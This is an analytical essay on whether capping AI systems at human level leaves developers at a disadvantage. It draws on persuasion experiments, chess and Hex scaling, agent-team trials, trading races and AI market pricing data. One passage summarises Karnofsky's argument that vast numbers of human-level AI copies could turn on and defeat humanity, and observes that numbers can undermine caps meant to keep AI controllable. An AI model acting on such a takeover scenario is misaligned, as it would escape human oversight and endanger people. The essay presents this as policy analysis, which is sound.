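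The AI's lead came from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were true. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier research that likewise found that making messages rich in facts did more to persuade people than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the reader.

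This is fairly reassuring for a developer considering a cap. A system that argued no better than a good debater but kept its machine speed might do nearly as well as a more able rival. If the cap also limited the system to human typing speed, it would lose the whole advantage.

A fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

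*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events have falsified, or soon will falsify, their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The donation result comes close to falsifying the persuasion prediction, because trained humans clearly lost to AI at getting participants to give money. But a few pence for a children's charity is a mild sacrifice, and many donors were probably glad to make it. Nobody in these experiments tried to talk people into a ruinous investment, which would test the prediction Narayanan and Kapoor made.

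The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither effect on giving was detectable. A campaign that reached voters just before polling day might keep much of the benefit, but one that wanted lasting converts would have to keep talking to them. Most voters will not type to a campaign for 14 minutes, and better arguments do little to win more of their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that for mass influence, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

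### Mathematics and hacking

Mathematics leaves AI room to surpass humans, and its results are quick to check. Famous problems have stayed open for a century or more, so the best humans have clearly not reached the limit. Finding a proof is also far harder than checking one. Barak and Edelman make the same point about science, noting that physicists needed generations to discover quantum mechanics, which universities now teach to undergraduates. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, which gives RL a clear score. Contest problems with known answers also provide one.

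Checking an ordinary written proof is much slower. Specialists may need months to go through a long argument, and one mistake can invalidate the rest. A claimed solution to a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis is therefore only a candidate until other mathematicians or a proof-checking program have confirmed it. Contest scores are also a weaker measure of research ability, because nobody knows the answer to a research problem in advance and part of the skill is choosing a question worth asking.

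Mathematicians race for credit, but once a proof is public everyone can use it, including a developer whose capped system could never have found it. That developer would lose prestige, and perhaps some customers, but it could still use the theorem. It would lose more if an uncapped rival kept a result secret, such as a better method for training AI.

In hacking, an attacker and a defender compete directly. The attacker usually learns at once whether an attack has worked, a program can try thousands of variations with little effort, and the attacker needs only one serious flaw that the defender missed. These conditions favour the side with the more capable system, so a capped defender is in a poor position against an uncapped attacker. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking but doubt that it will do so at strategy.

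Barak and Edelman also describe how defenders might reduce the returns to skill. Programmers can write software together with a mathematical proof that it does only what its specification allows. This takes a lot of work by hand, but they think AI with short-term goals could make it far more common. If a hospital's records system has no exploitable flaw, a superhuman attacker does no better against its software than a mediocre one. The attacker may still trick a member of staff into giving away a password, so skill at persuasion would still matter. Most organisations run old software without such proofs, so for now greater skill can still help attackers a lot.

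### Laboratory biology

Amodei is most optimistic about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way of editing genes, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the rate. His evidence is that the same few people often make several such discoveries, and that some came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind today's gene editing, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see they could use it to edit any gene. If he is right, a missing idea held biology back for a generation, and greater ability would speed up progress a great deal.

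Two studies from 2026 suggest that ideas are only part of the problem, though they tested beginners, not superhuman systems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people with little training answered biology questions and wrote code for laboratory work, all on a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, and their average score on one coding task from 0.17 to 0.78. But on long-form virology questions, people with ordinary internet access did about as well as those with language models.

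*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone for a series of practical tasks in a laboratory. The two groups had similar experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 points out of 30 on a questionnaire about their laboratory background. Only 5.2 per cent of those with language models completed the whole series, against 6.6 per cent of those without. With so few successes in either group, the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. Its results still make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent laboratory workers, even if they helped them with written tasks.

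Handling cells takes practice, and a mistake may not show up for days. An uncapped AI that directed skilled technicians or laboratory robots would avoid some of these limits, as Amodei expects, so the trial is weak evidence of what a superhuman system could do for a drug company. But the company and its rivals would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

### Diplomacy, where it helps to play like a human

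In Go, a program that ignored human play overtook one that copied it. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over Europe, gave the opposite result. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and nobody can win without at least tacit help from others. Researchers mostly study the "no-press" version, in which players may not talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

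*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy by playing against itself, with no human data. It decisively beat top humans in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, its results depended on the other players. Six copies of DORA overwhelmingly beat a single rival program, but one copy among six rivals did slightly worse than earlier programs that had learned from human games. The paper attributes this to DORA's conventions, which work well among its own copies but differ greatly from human ones.

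Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the program close to human play while it learned to win. Roughly, their method chooses moves to maximise

expected score − λ × distance from human play

where the distance measures how far the program's move probabilities differ from those of a network trained to imitate people. If λ is zero, the program cares only about winning. As λ grows, it approaches a pure imitator. The program that came out of this, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Its two versions had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

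Diplodocus shows that where an AI depends on cooperation from people, an uncapped developer gains from staying near human behaviour, and a rule that keeps systems there sacrifices less performance than it would in Go. It does not show that a pure imitator would have done as well, because Diplodocus still used RL. The advantage of staying near human behaviour may not last. An imitator that knows the customs of six human players would be an outsider among six copies of DORA. If uncapped systems came to make most decisions in a market or an alliance, the partners of a system trained on people might no longer behave like people.

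### How the domains compare

Of the domains below, only hacking has ample room for superhuman skill, direct competition, results that can be checked quickly, and a weak bottleneck, so capping AI at human level is probably the greatest disadvantage there.

| Domain | Room above the best humans | Head-to-head rivalry | Speed of checking | Main bottleneck | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
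| Hacking | Large while software has flaws | Direct | Immediate | Access to the target | Weak: an inference from how attacks work |
| Mathematics | Large | Slight once proofs are public | Fast for formal proofs, slow for others | Choosing good questions | Firm for contests, weaker for research |
| Persuasion in text | Moderate, mostly from volume | Direct in campaigns | Minutes to days, by survey | People's attention | Firm for immediate effects, which fade |
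| Forecasting | Disputed | Direct in markets | Slow: the event must happen | Chance | Moderate: near parity with top humans |
| Laboratory biology | Probably large for new ideas | Some, through patents | Days to years | Experiments, skilled hands, trials | Weak: the trial tested novices with 2025 models |
| Long-range strategy | Small, if Barak and Edelman are right | Direct | Years | Chance | Weak: human test scores and argument |
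| Diplomacy without talking | Some, for systems that know human customs | Direct, but players need allies | Hours | Other players' cooperation | Firm, but from a single game |

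## Can speed and numbers make up for lower quality?

The delivery company could make up for slower routes by putting more vans on the road. Similarly, a developer with a capped system can give it longer to think about each problem, let it try each problem many times and keep the best result, or run many copies that share the work. All of these take more computing power, and each extra unit tends to help less than the one before.

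### More thinking time

A chess program with more time can examine more positions before it moves. In 2016, Andreas Strangmüller measured how much the extra time helps, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics*. He played Komodo 9.3, a leading program of the time, against a copy of itself that had twice as much time. He then repeated the match at longer and longer times, with 3,000 games at each step.

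| Seconds per player per game | Elo points gained | Games drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 144 | 49 |
| 40 against 20 | 133 | 54 |
| 80 against 40 | 112 | 58 |
| 160 against 80 | 101 | 63 |
| 320 against 160 | 93 | 65 |
| 640 against 320 | 73 | 70 |
| 1,280 against 640 | 59 | 73 |
| 2,560 against 1,280 | 51 | 77 |

A 144-point gain means the copy with more time scored 70 per cent, and a 51-point gain means it scored 57 per cent. The copy with less time won about 5 per cent of games at every step. The gain fell because more and more games ended in draws, so part of the decline may come from chess itself, where two very strong players seldom beat each other.

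Other testers found the same pattern with different numbers. *Experiments*, on rebel13.nl, reports matches in which doubling Stockfish 9's time gained it 109 points in very fast games and about 45 in slow ones. Blass (2026) claimed, without giving data, that today's best programs gain almost nothing from doubling the time, in the forum post *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*. Kai Laskos, an experienced tester, warned in the forum thread *Doubling of time control* that the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and the rating method, so no single figure holds for chess in general.

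Extra time can greatly strengthen a chess program that plays at roughly human level. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* measures how the rating of Stockfish 8 changed as the number of positions it could examine per move was repeatedly halved. With 68,000 positions its rating was about 2,800, close to that of Garry Kasparov when he was world champion. With 256 times as many it was about 3,300, enough to score 95 per cent against the slower version. The matches were short and the gain varied from step to step, but the total gain is large. A regulator who tested this program at the smaller setting would have placed it at human level, and its owner could have taken it far beyond that by letting it think for longer.

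Near the top of that range, Stockfish lost only 14 points when the number of positions was halved, compared with 335 at the bottom. Guid and Bratko, who studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, found that how quickly the returns fall depends partly on the quality of a program's evaluation function, which judges how good a position is. An imitator that judges positions differently may therefore gain more or less from extra time than Stockfish did.

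In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra computing power during play can make up for less during training. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. While extra training still helped, each tenfold increase in training added about 500 Elo points. A version trained with a tenth of the computing power could reach the same strength by using about 15 times as much during play.

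At that rate, if a rival trained with 100 times as much computing power, a developer under an input cap would need 15 × 15 = 225 times as much as the rival during play. The trade also has a limit, because each version's strength levelled off once its search was large enough. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites later work that found the same relation between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. Nobody has shown that the exchange rate between training and play applies to language models.

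A developer pays for training once but pays for thinking time with every answer. Using 15 times as much computing power per answer may be sensible for a drug company that asks a few hundred hard questions a year, but it would be ruinously expensive for a chatbot that answers a billion easy ones.

### More attempts

Suppose the delivery company's imitator can draw up many different plans for the same day's deliveries, and that their quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Most plans are near the average, and about one in 1,000 is more than three standard deviations above it. If the company makes n plans and uses the best one, the expected quality is

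average + e(n) × standard deviation

where e(n) is about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The tenth plan costs as much as the first, but the next 990 together add only about as much as the first ten did. To reach 4.4 standard deviations the company would need 100,000 plans.

Jones noticed that a similar model fits his Hex results. In this model, two players each draw one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time, and a Hex program with twice its opponent's training won about as often. Jones called the match a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games, but it suggests that extra computing power may help largely by giving a player more ideas to choose from.

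The company benefits from 1,000 plans only if it can tell which one is best. If it picks at random, the expected result is an average plan, however many it has made. Most real tests are somewhere between useless and perfect. When a judge's scores have a correlation of r with true quality, and both follow bell curves, the expected gain shrinks to

r × e(n) × standard deviation

If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual quality of plans, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is about 1.6 standard deviations better than average. A company with a perfect test would do almost as well choosing from ten plans. For difficult work, improving the test may therefore be a better use of money than making more attempts.

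The company can easily test delivery plans in a simulator. In work without such a test, like legal strategy, a capped AI might have to judge its own drafts, and it may reject the best one if that draft relies on reasoning beyond the AI's level.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand it the same way every time. If the attempts share half of their variation, the gain falls by about 30 per cent. Making more attempts doesn't help at all if none of them could contain the right idea, as the Nvidia researchers found for some problems.

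### More workers

Copies that divide a job run into a different limit. Suppose programmers are writing new dispatch software for the company. They can split 90 per cent of the work, but the other 10 per cent has to happen in order, because nobody can test the finished program before the parts exist. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the speed-up from N workers as

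speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

where p is the share of the work that they can split. With p = 0.9, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, and 100 workers about 9.2 times as fast. No number of workers can reach 10 times. If they can split only half of the work, the limit is 2.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. It treats work that needs new human thinking as the part of a job that can't be split among workers. It also mentions John Gustafson's counterpoint that people with more workers usually take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. A developer with a million capped agents might not finish one program much faster than a developer with a hundred, but could write thousands of programs at once.

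Amdahl's formula assumes that the workers never get in each other's way. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a term E for how efficiently agents coordinate, replacing N with N × E. Ten agents at 50 per cent efficiency would then speed up the dispatch software 3.6 times instead of 5.3 times.

Faster thinking shortens even the steps that must be done in sequence, which adding more agents does not. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person finishes every part of the job in a tenth of the time, except where it has to wait for a person, a machine or an experiment. Chess shows a small version of this difference. In tests that *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023) reproduces, Stockfish gained 218 Elo points from eight times the thinking time and 179 from running eight searches in parallel.

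*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested whether teams of language models behave as Amdahl's law predicts. Teams running GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash worked on coding jobs that differed in how much work had to happen in sequence. Larger teams generally sped up the highly parallel jobs more than the others, though the results varied by model.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups. On financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at once, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.63. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned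 one agent to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

Teams also stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Without a coordinator to check the work, mistakes spread. Based on the agents' logs, coordination failures multiplied errors by an estimated 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. However, teams failed at most about 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

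Kim and colleagues gave each team roughly the same total budget of steps as the single agent, so their results show the effect of dividing the work but not of using more steps, which a capped developer would want to do. They also used models from 2025, and their fitted formula explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in results. The contrast between financial analysis and Minecraft is large enough to hold despite both limitations, and it is what Amdahl's law would suggest.

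In a more recent trial, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library system (*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*). They counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which largely determine the bill. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and then rose. Eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to communicate, and 32 agents form 496. The total bill rose with every increase in team size. Token counts don't measure quality or speed, so a developer in a hurry might still prefer 32 agents.

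### When speed alone decides

In high-frequency trading, firms' computers buy and sell shares faster than any person can react. When news moves a share's price, offers posted a moment earlier are out of date. Fast firms race to buy at the old price, and the firms that posted the offers race to cancel them. The exchange handles messages in the order they arrive, so a firm that is first by a millionth of a second wins the whole prize. Every competitor knows what to do, so better judgement adds almost nothing.

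Ordinary market records show only the winners of races between trading firms, so Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed attempts. Their sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. For a typical share in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies, a race happened about once a minute and most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Trades in these races made up about 20 per cent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of all wins and losses.

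The average race was worth only about half the smallest amount a price can move. Across the world's stock markets, the prizes add up to about $5 billion a year. The races cost other traders about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or £5 on a £100,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market rules which ended the races would cut the cost of trading quickly by 17 per cent.

An AI developer would lose all of these trading races if it capped its system's speed, but none if it capped only the quality of the system's judgement. When traders all buy faster equipment, they end up roughly where they started, except that they have spent money.

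Some exchanges have slowed the race with speed bumps, which are short, deliberate delays. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The bump works because IEX watches prices elsewhere without the delay, and can update certain orders before a fast trader reaches them. Delaying everyone equally would not change who comes first.

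An exchange can use a speed bump to cap trading speed without inspecting traders' computers, because every order has to pass through the exchange. The speed bump protects only trades made there, and firms that dislike it can trade elsewhere. A cap on the quality of an AI's thinking may be harder to impose, because that thinking doesn't pass through any single point.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

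Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems would be formidable even if none were smarter than a skilled person. Karnofsky was writing about AIs that turned on humanity, but his reasoning also applies to a company or country that limited itself to human-level systems.

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that a human-level AI would take 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 calculations per second to run. The computing power used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. A developer could therefore use the computers that trained the system to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

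That would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and could research ways to run more copies on the same machines. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei predicts fewer copies working at higher speed. He expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though slower software and the physical world may hold them back.

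The estimate of several hundred million copies depends on both assumptions. If running the system took 100 times as much computing power, the same machines could run only a few million copies. In the reply *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers, or that they would be useful outside industries that can absorb many people doing intellectual work. The agent trials give this doubt some support, because adding workers helped only where the work divided easily.

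A large number of human-level AI researchers could still work on millions of separate problems at once, so a capped developer could probably compete in fields that consist of many small, checkable tasks. The answer may differ in war, where Lanchester's laws describe how far numbers offset quality. Karnofsky's argument is also a problem for people who favour caps on safety grounds, because the more effectively numbers replace quality, the less a limit on quality does to keep AI weak enough to control. An AI that reasons like a good engineer but a hundred times faster might satisfy a cap on quality and break a cap on work done per day, and nobody has settled which of these a human-level cap should limit.

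### What if the rival buys more too?

An uncapped rival can also buy longer thinking, more attempts and more copies. If both sides spend the same, the capped developer has not closed the gap and may not have narrowed it. The Stockfish tests include three matches between successive versions of the program, each run with ten seconds per player and then with 60.

| Newer version against older | Elo lead with 10 seconds | Elo lead with 60 seconds |
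|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 against 7 | 96 | 100 |
| Stockfish 9 against 8 | 58 | 69 |
| Stockfish 10 against 9 | 71 | 66 |

Giving both programs six times as much time hardly changed the newer one's lead. To narrow it, the older one would have needed extra time that the newer one did not get.

A capped developer can get such an advantage if its rivals are short of computing power. In Hex, a program with a tenth of its opponent's training would match that opponent if it had 15 times as much computing power during play, and would beat it with more. A rival that had spent most of its budget on training, or could not buy enough chips, might be unable to respond. But the shortage has to be severe and long-lasting.

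The capped developer can also make more attempts for the same money if its system is much cheaper to run. Suppose each attempt costs a hundredth as much as the rival's, both sides can always recognise their best attempt, and the quality of attempts varies equally on both sides. The table shows the expected best result when both sides spend the same amount, in standard deviations above the capped system's average.

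| Attempts the rival buys | Attempts the capped developer buys | Capped developer's best | Rival's best if its average is 1 higher | Rival's best if its average is 3 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 6.2 |

If the rival's system is one standard deviation better, the cheap system wins at every budget shown, but its lead shrinks from 1.5 to 0.2 as spending rises. If the rival's system is three standard deviations better, even 100 times as many attempts are not enough. A low price therefore helps most when the gap in ability is small and customers spend little on each task.

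An uncapped developer can also sell a cheap human-level system and use its best system only where the extra expense is worthwhile. The capped developer would then match its rival, but not beat it, in work that suits cheap systems. Its lasting saving would come from not training ever more capable models. On Karnofsky's figures, skipping one large training run would free enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of its system for a year. To match them, the rival would have to buy that computing power on top of its training run.

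## Do firms lose customers when their AI is less capable?

A developer that sells a capped model risks losing customers directly to a better one. A firm that uses a capped model but doesn't sell it, like the delivery company, loses customers only if its own product gets worse, and something other than the AI's ability often limits that product.

Much of the public evidence about sellers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers use hundreds of models from competing companies. It publishes prices and usage. About half of its recent traffic is programming, and its customers are disproportionately young companies that build apps, so its data is a poor guide to what hospitals or banks buy.

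### How fast do buyers switch?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines data from OpenRouter and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter handled about 60 per cent of its traffic in December 2025. The same ten had handled about 30 per cent three months earlier, and none of them had been released as of February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year.

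Many of these switches are between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Anthropic kept these customers by offering them a better model, which a developer that has already reached its cap cannot do.

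Customers' habits slow their departure. On Azure, more than half of firms use a single model in any month, and most of the others send nearly all their requests to one. The industry report *State of AI* (2026), which draws on OpenRouter's records, tracked groups of users by the month they first tried a model. About 40 per cent of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than in later groups. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never had such a loyal group. *State of AI* suggests that customers build their software around the first model that solves a hard problem for them, and that few such problems are left for a model that arrives behind the frontier. If so, a capped developer might keep many of its old customers for a while but win few loyal new ones.

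Low prices attract customers too. OpenAI discounted Terra and Luna, two cheaper models in its GPT-5.6 family, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only by a tenth for Sol, the most capable of the three, which stayed at full price. Most of the share OpenAI gained came from other companies. Nearly a third of those who tried a discounted model stayed.

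### What discount would make up for a weaker model?

Demirer and colleagues measured ability with the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks. Across 152 models, prices were about 3.9 per cent higher for each extra point. The increases compound, so prices are 48 per cent higher for ten extra points and 118 per cent higher for twenty.

Ability alone explained about a tenth of the variation in prices. Much more of it depended on whether a model was open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with suitable computers can run it. Open models were 87 per cent cheaper than closed ones with the same score, yet closed models kept most of the traffic throughout 2025.

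In December 2025 about nine tenths of OpenRouter's traffic went to models scoring 60 or less, though the best available scored just over 70. If a capped developer's model scores 60 and its rival's scores 70, then at a price difference of 3.9 per cent a point, the capped model would typically sell for 32 per cent less (e^(−0.39) ≈ 0.68).

How much business that discount wins back depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at −1.11. If it is the same at every price, then

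new usage / old usage = (new price / old price)^(−1.11)

and a 32 per cent discount raises usage by about 54 per cent. That would exactly make up for the gap if the gap had cost the developer 35 per cent of its usage. The developer would have its old volume back, but with about a third less revenue. If the gap had cost half its usage, it would need a 46 per cent discount, and if nine tenths, 87 per cent.

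The −1.11 comes from companies hosting identical open models, and customers can switch between those more easily than between models that behave differently. *State of AI* compared all models on OpenRouter and found that a price 10 per cent lower was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. At that rate, no realistic discount would recover a third of lost business. But the comparison understates how much customers care about price, because better models are more expensive and more popular. The response to OpenAI's discounts also suggests that customers are much more sensitive to price than the comparison implies.

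### How much business do cheaper models keep?

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a study by Nagle and Yue, who found that about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic went to closed models between May and September 2025. Customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for them, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 per cent as well.

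Between January and July 2026, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 to 23 per cent of the traffic. Their volume still rose from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, because total traffic grew from 7.5 to 58 trillion. Cheaper models took most of that growth. This fits the prediction in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* that customers with low-value tasks move to cheap open models while those with high-value tasks stay with premium ones.

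A developer that caps its AI at human level could still get plenty of business from tasks that don't need the best model. In late 2025, the models people used for translation scored an average of 32 on the Intelligence Index, while the models they used for programming averaged 51. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but never at the frontier, attracted a lot of new usage without visibly taking any from its rivals.

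### Does the best model take the whole market?

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained why a slightly better performer can earn many times as much as the next one. Customers don't treat lesser talent as a good substitute, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. The best performer can also serve a huge audience with little more effort than a small one, for instance by making a recording. When both conditions hold, the best performers charge more and sell to more people, so the market is close to winner-take-most.

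A version of Rosen's reasoning shows when a weaker AI becomes almost worthless. Suppose the delivery company pays an AI a price p for each software fix, and pays a programmer s to check it. The fix works with probability q, and if it fails the company tries again. The average cost of a working fix is

(p + s) / q

If the best model costs £2 per fix, checking each fix costs £8 and 90 per cent of fixes work, each working fix costs £11.11. A model whose fixes work 81 per cent of the time has to be priced at £1 to match that. At 72 per cent it has to be free, and below that even a free model costs more per working fix. But if a computer can check the fixes at no cost, the 72 per cent model can be priced at £1.60 and still match the best one. A capped model is therefore worst placed where people must spend a lot of time checking its work.

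The market for language models only partly fits Rosen's theory. His second condition holds imperfectly, because every answer uses computing power. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded what its computers could serve, and it temporarily had to stop accepting new subscribers.

The most capable model does not get most of the usage either. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal companies. Many categories of use scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about the same as two or three equal companies. Translation was the most concentrated, at nearly 8,000, although translators used the least capable models. Concentration was much lower across all categories combined.

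Spending is more lopsided than usage. According to figures in *State of AI*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet processed about 1.5 times as many tokens as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 13 times the price, so customers spent roughly 20 times as much on it. For most of the period studied, Anthropic received more than 60 per cent of what OpenRouter's customers spent on programming. A developer that capped its AI at human level could handle a large share of the world's requests and still earn a small share of the revenue.

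People who use chatbots themselves also care about how a model writes. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used votes from LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In its preliminary estimates, the value an average user got from chatbots rose by 38 to 54 per cent between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater intelligence accounted for 61 per cent of the gain, and tone, readability and formatting for the rest. Intelligence accounted for 71 per cent of the gain in coding but only slightly more than half in practical advice. After releasing the more capable GPT-5, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o because many users preferred GPT-4o's style.

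Share prices suggest that a capped developer would be safer if it also had another business, such as cloud services or phones. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu AI fell 35 per cent and shares in MiniMax fell 17 per cent. Both companies depend on selling models, and Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open model until then. Alibaba, which also develops AI but has many other businesses, fell 0.7 per cent, and Xiaomi rose 3.9 per cent. Taboga warns that company earnings and a wider fall in semiconductor shares also moved prices that week.

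### Firms that use AI rather than sell it

For firms that buy AI, most of the evidence comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They counted commits, which are saved changes to code. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent.

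The gains shrank at each later stage of production. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total app usage did not rise.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute this to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. The standard formula for this, with AI and human effort weighted equally for illustration, is

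output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A and H are the amounts of AI and human effort compared with the starting point, and −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent, and no further increase can push the gain above that. A delivery company whose capped tool doubled its programmers' AI effort would then be only about 4 per cent behind a competitor whose tool increased it tenfold. With a weight of 80 per cent on the AI, the competitor's lead would be about 14 per cent.

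The formula assumes that people keep doing the same part of the work, but this did not hold at one company that had set a target of doubling output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked the company's pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers' output stayed flat, and the company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review. The share of changes that programmers later undid fell slightly, so by this measure there was no sign that quality suffered.

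Code changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same programmer in the same month, though the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the researchers could not measure.

A cap is only a small disadvantage to the user as long as human review limits how fast work gets done. The disadvantage grows if a better AI can safely take over the review and a capped one can't. The company's experience suggests that firms will try to hand review over to AI as soon as they believe it is good enough.

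An earlier measurement found an even smaller effect on output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) examined 30 million commits by 160,000 programmers and estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. This raised output by 3.6 per cent. That figure is for the end of 2024, before autonomous agents were common. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that only experienced programmers benefited.

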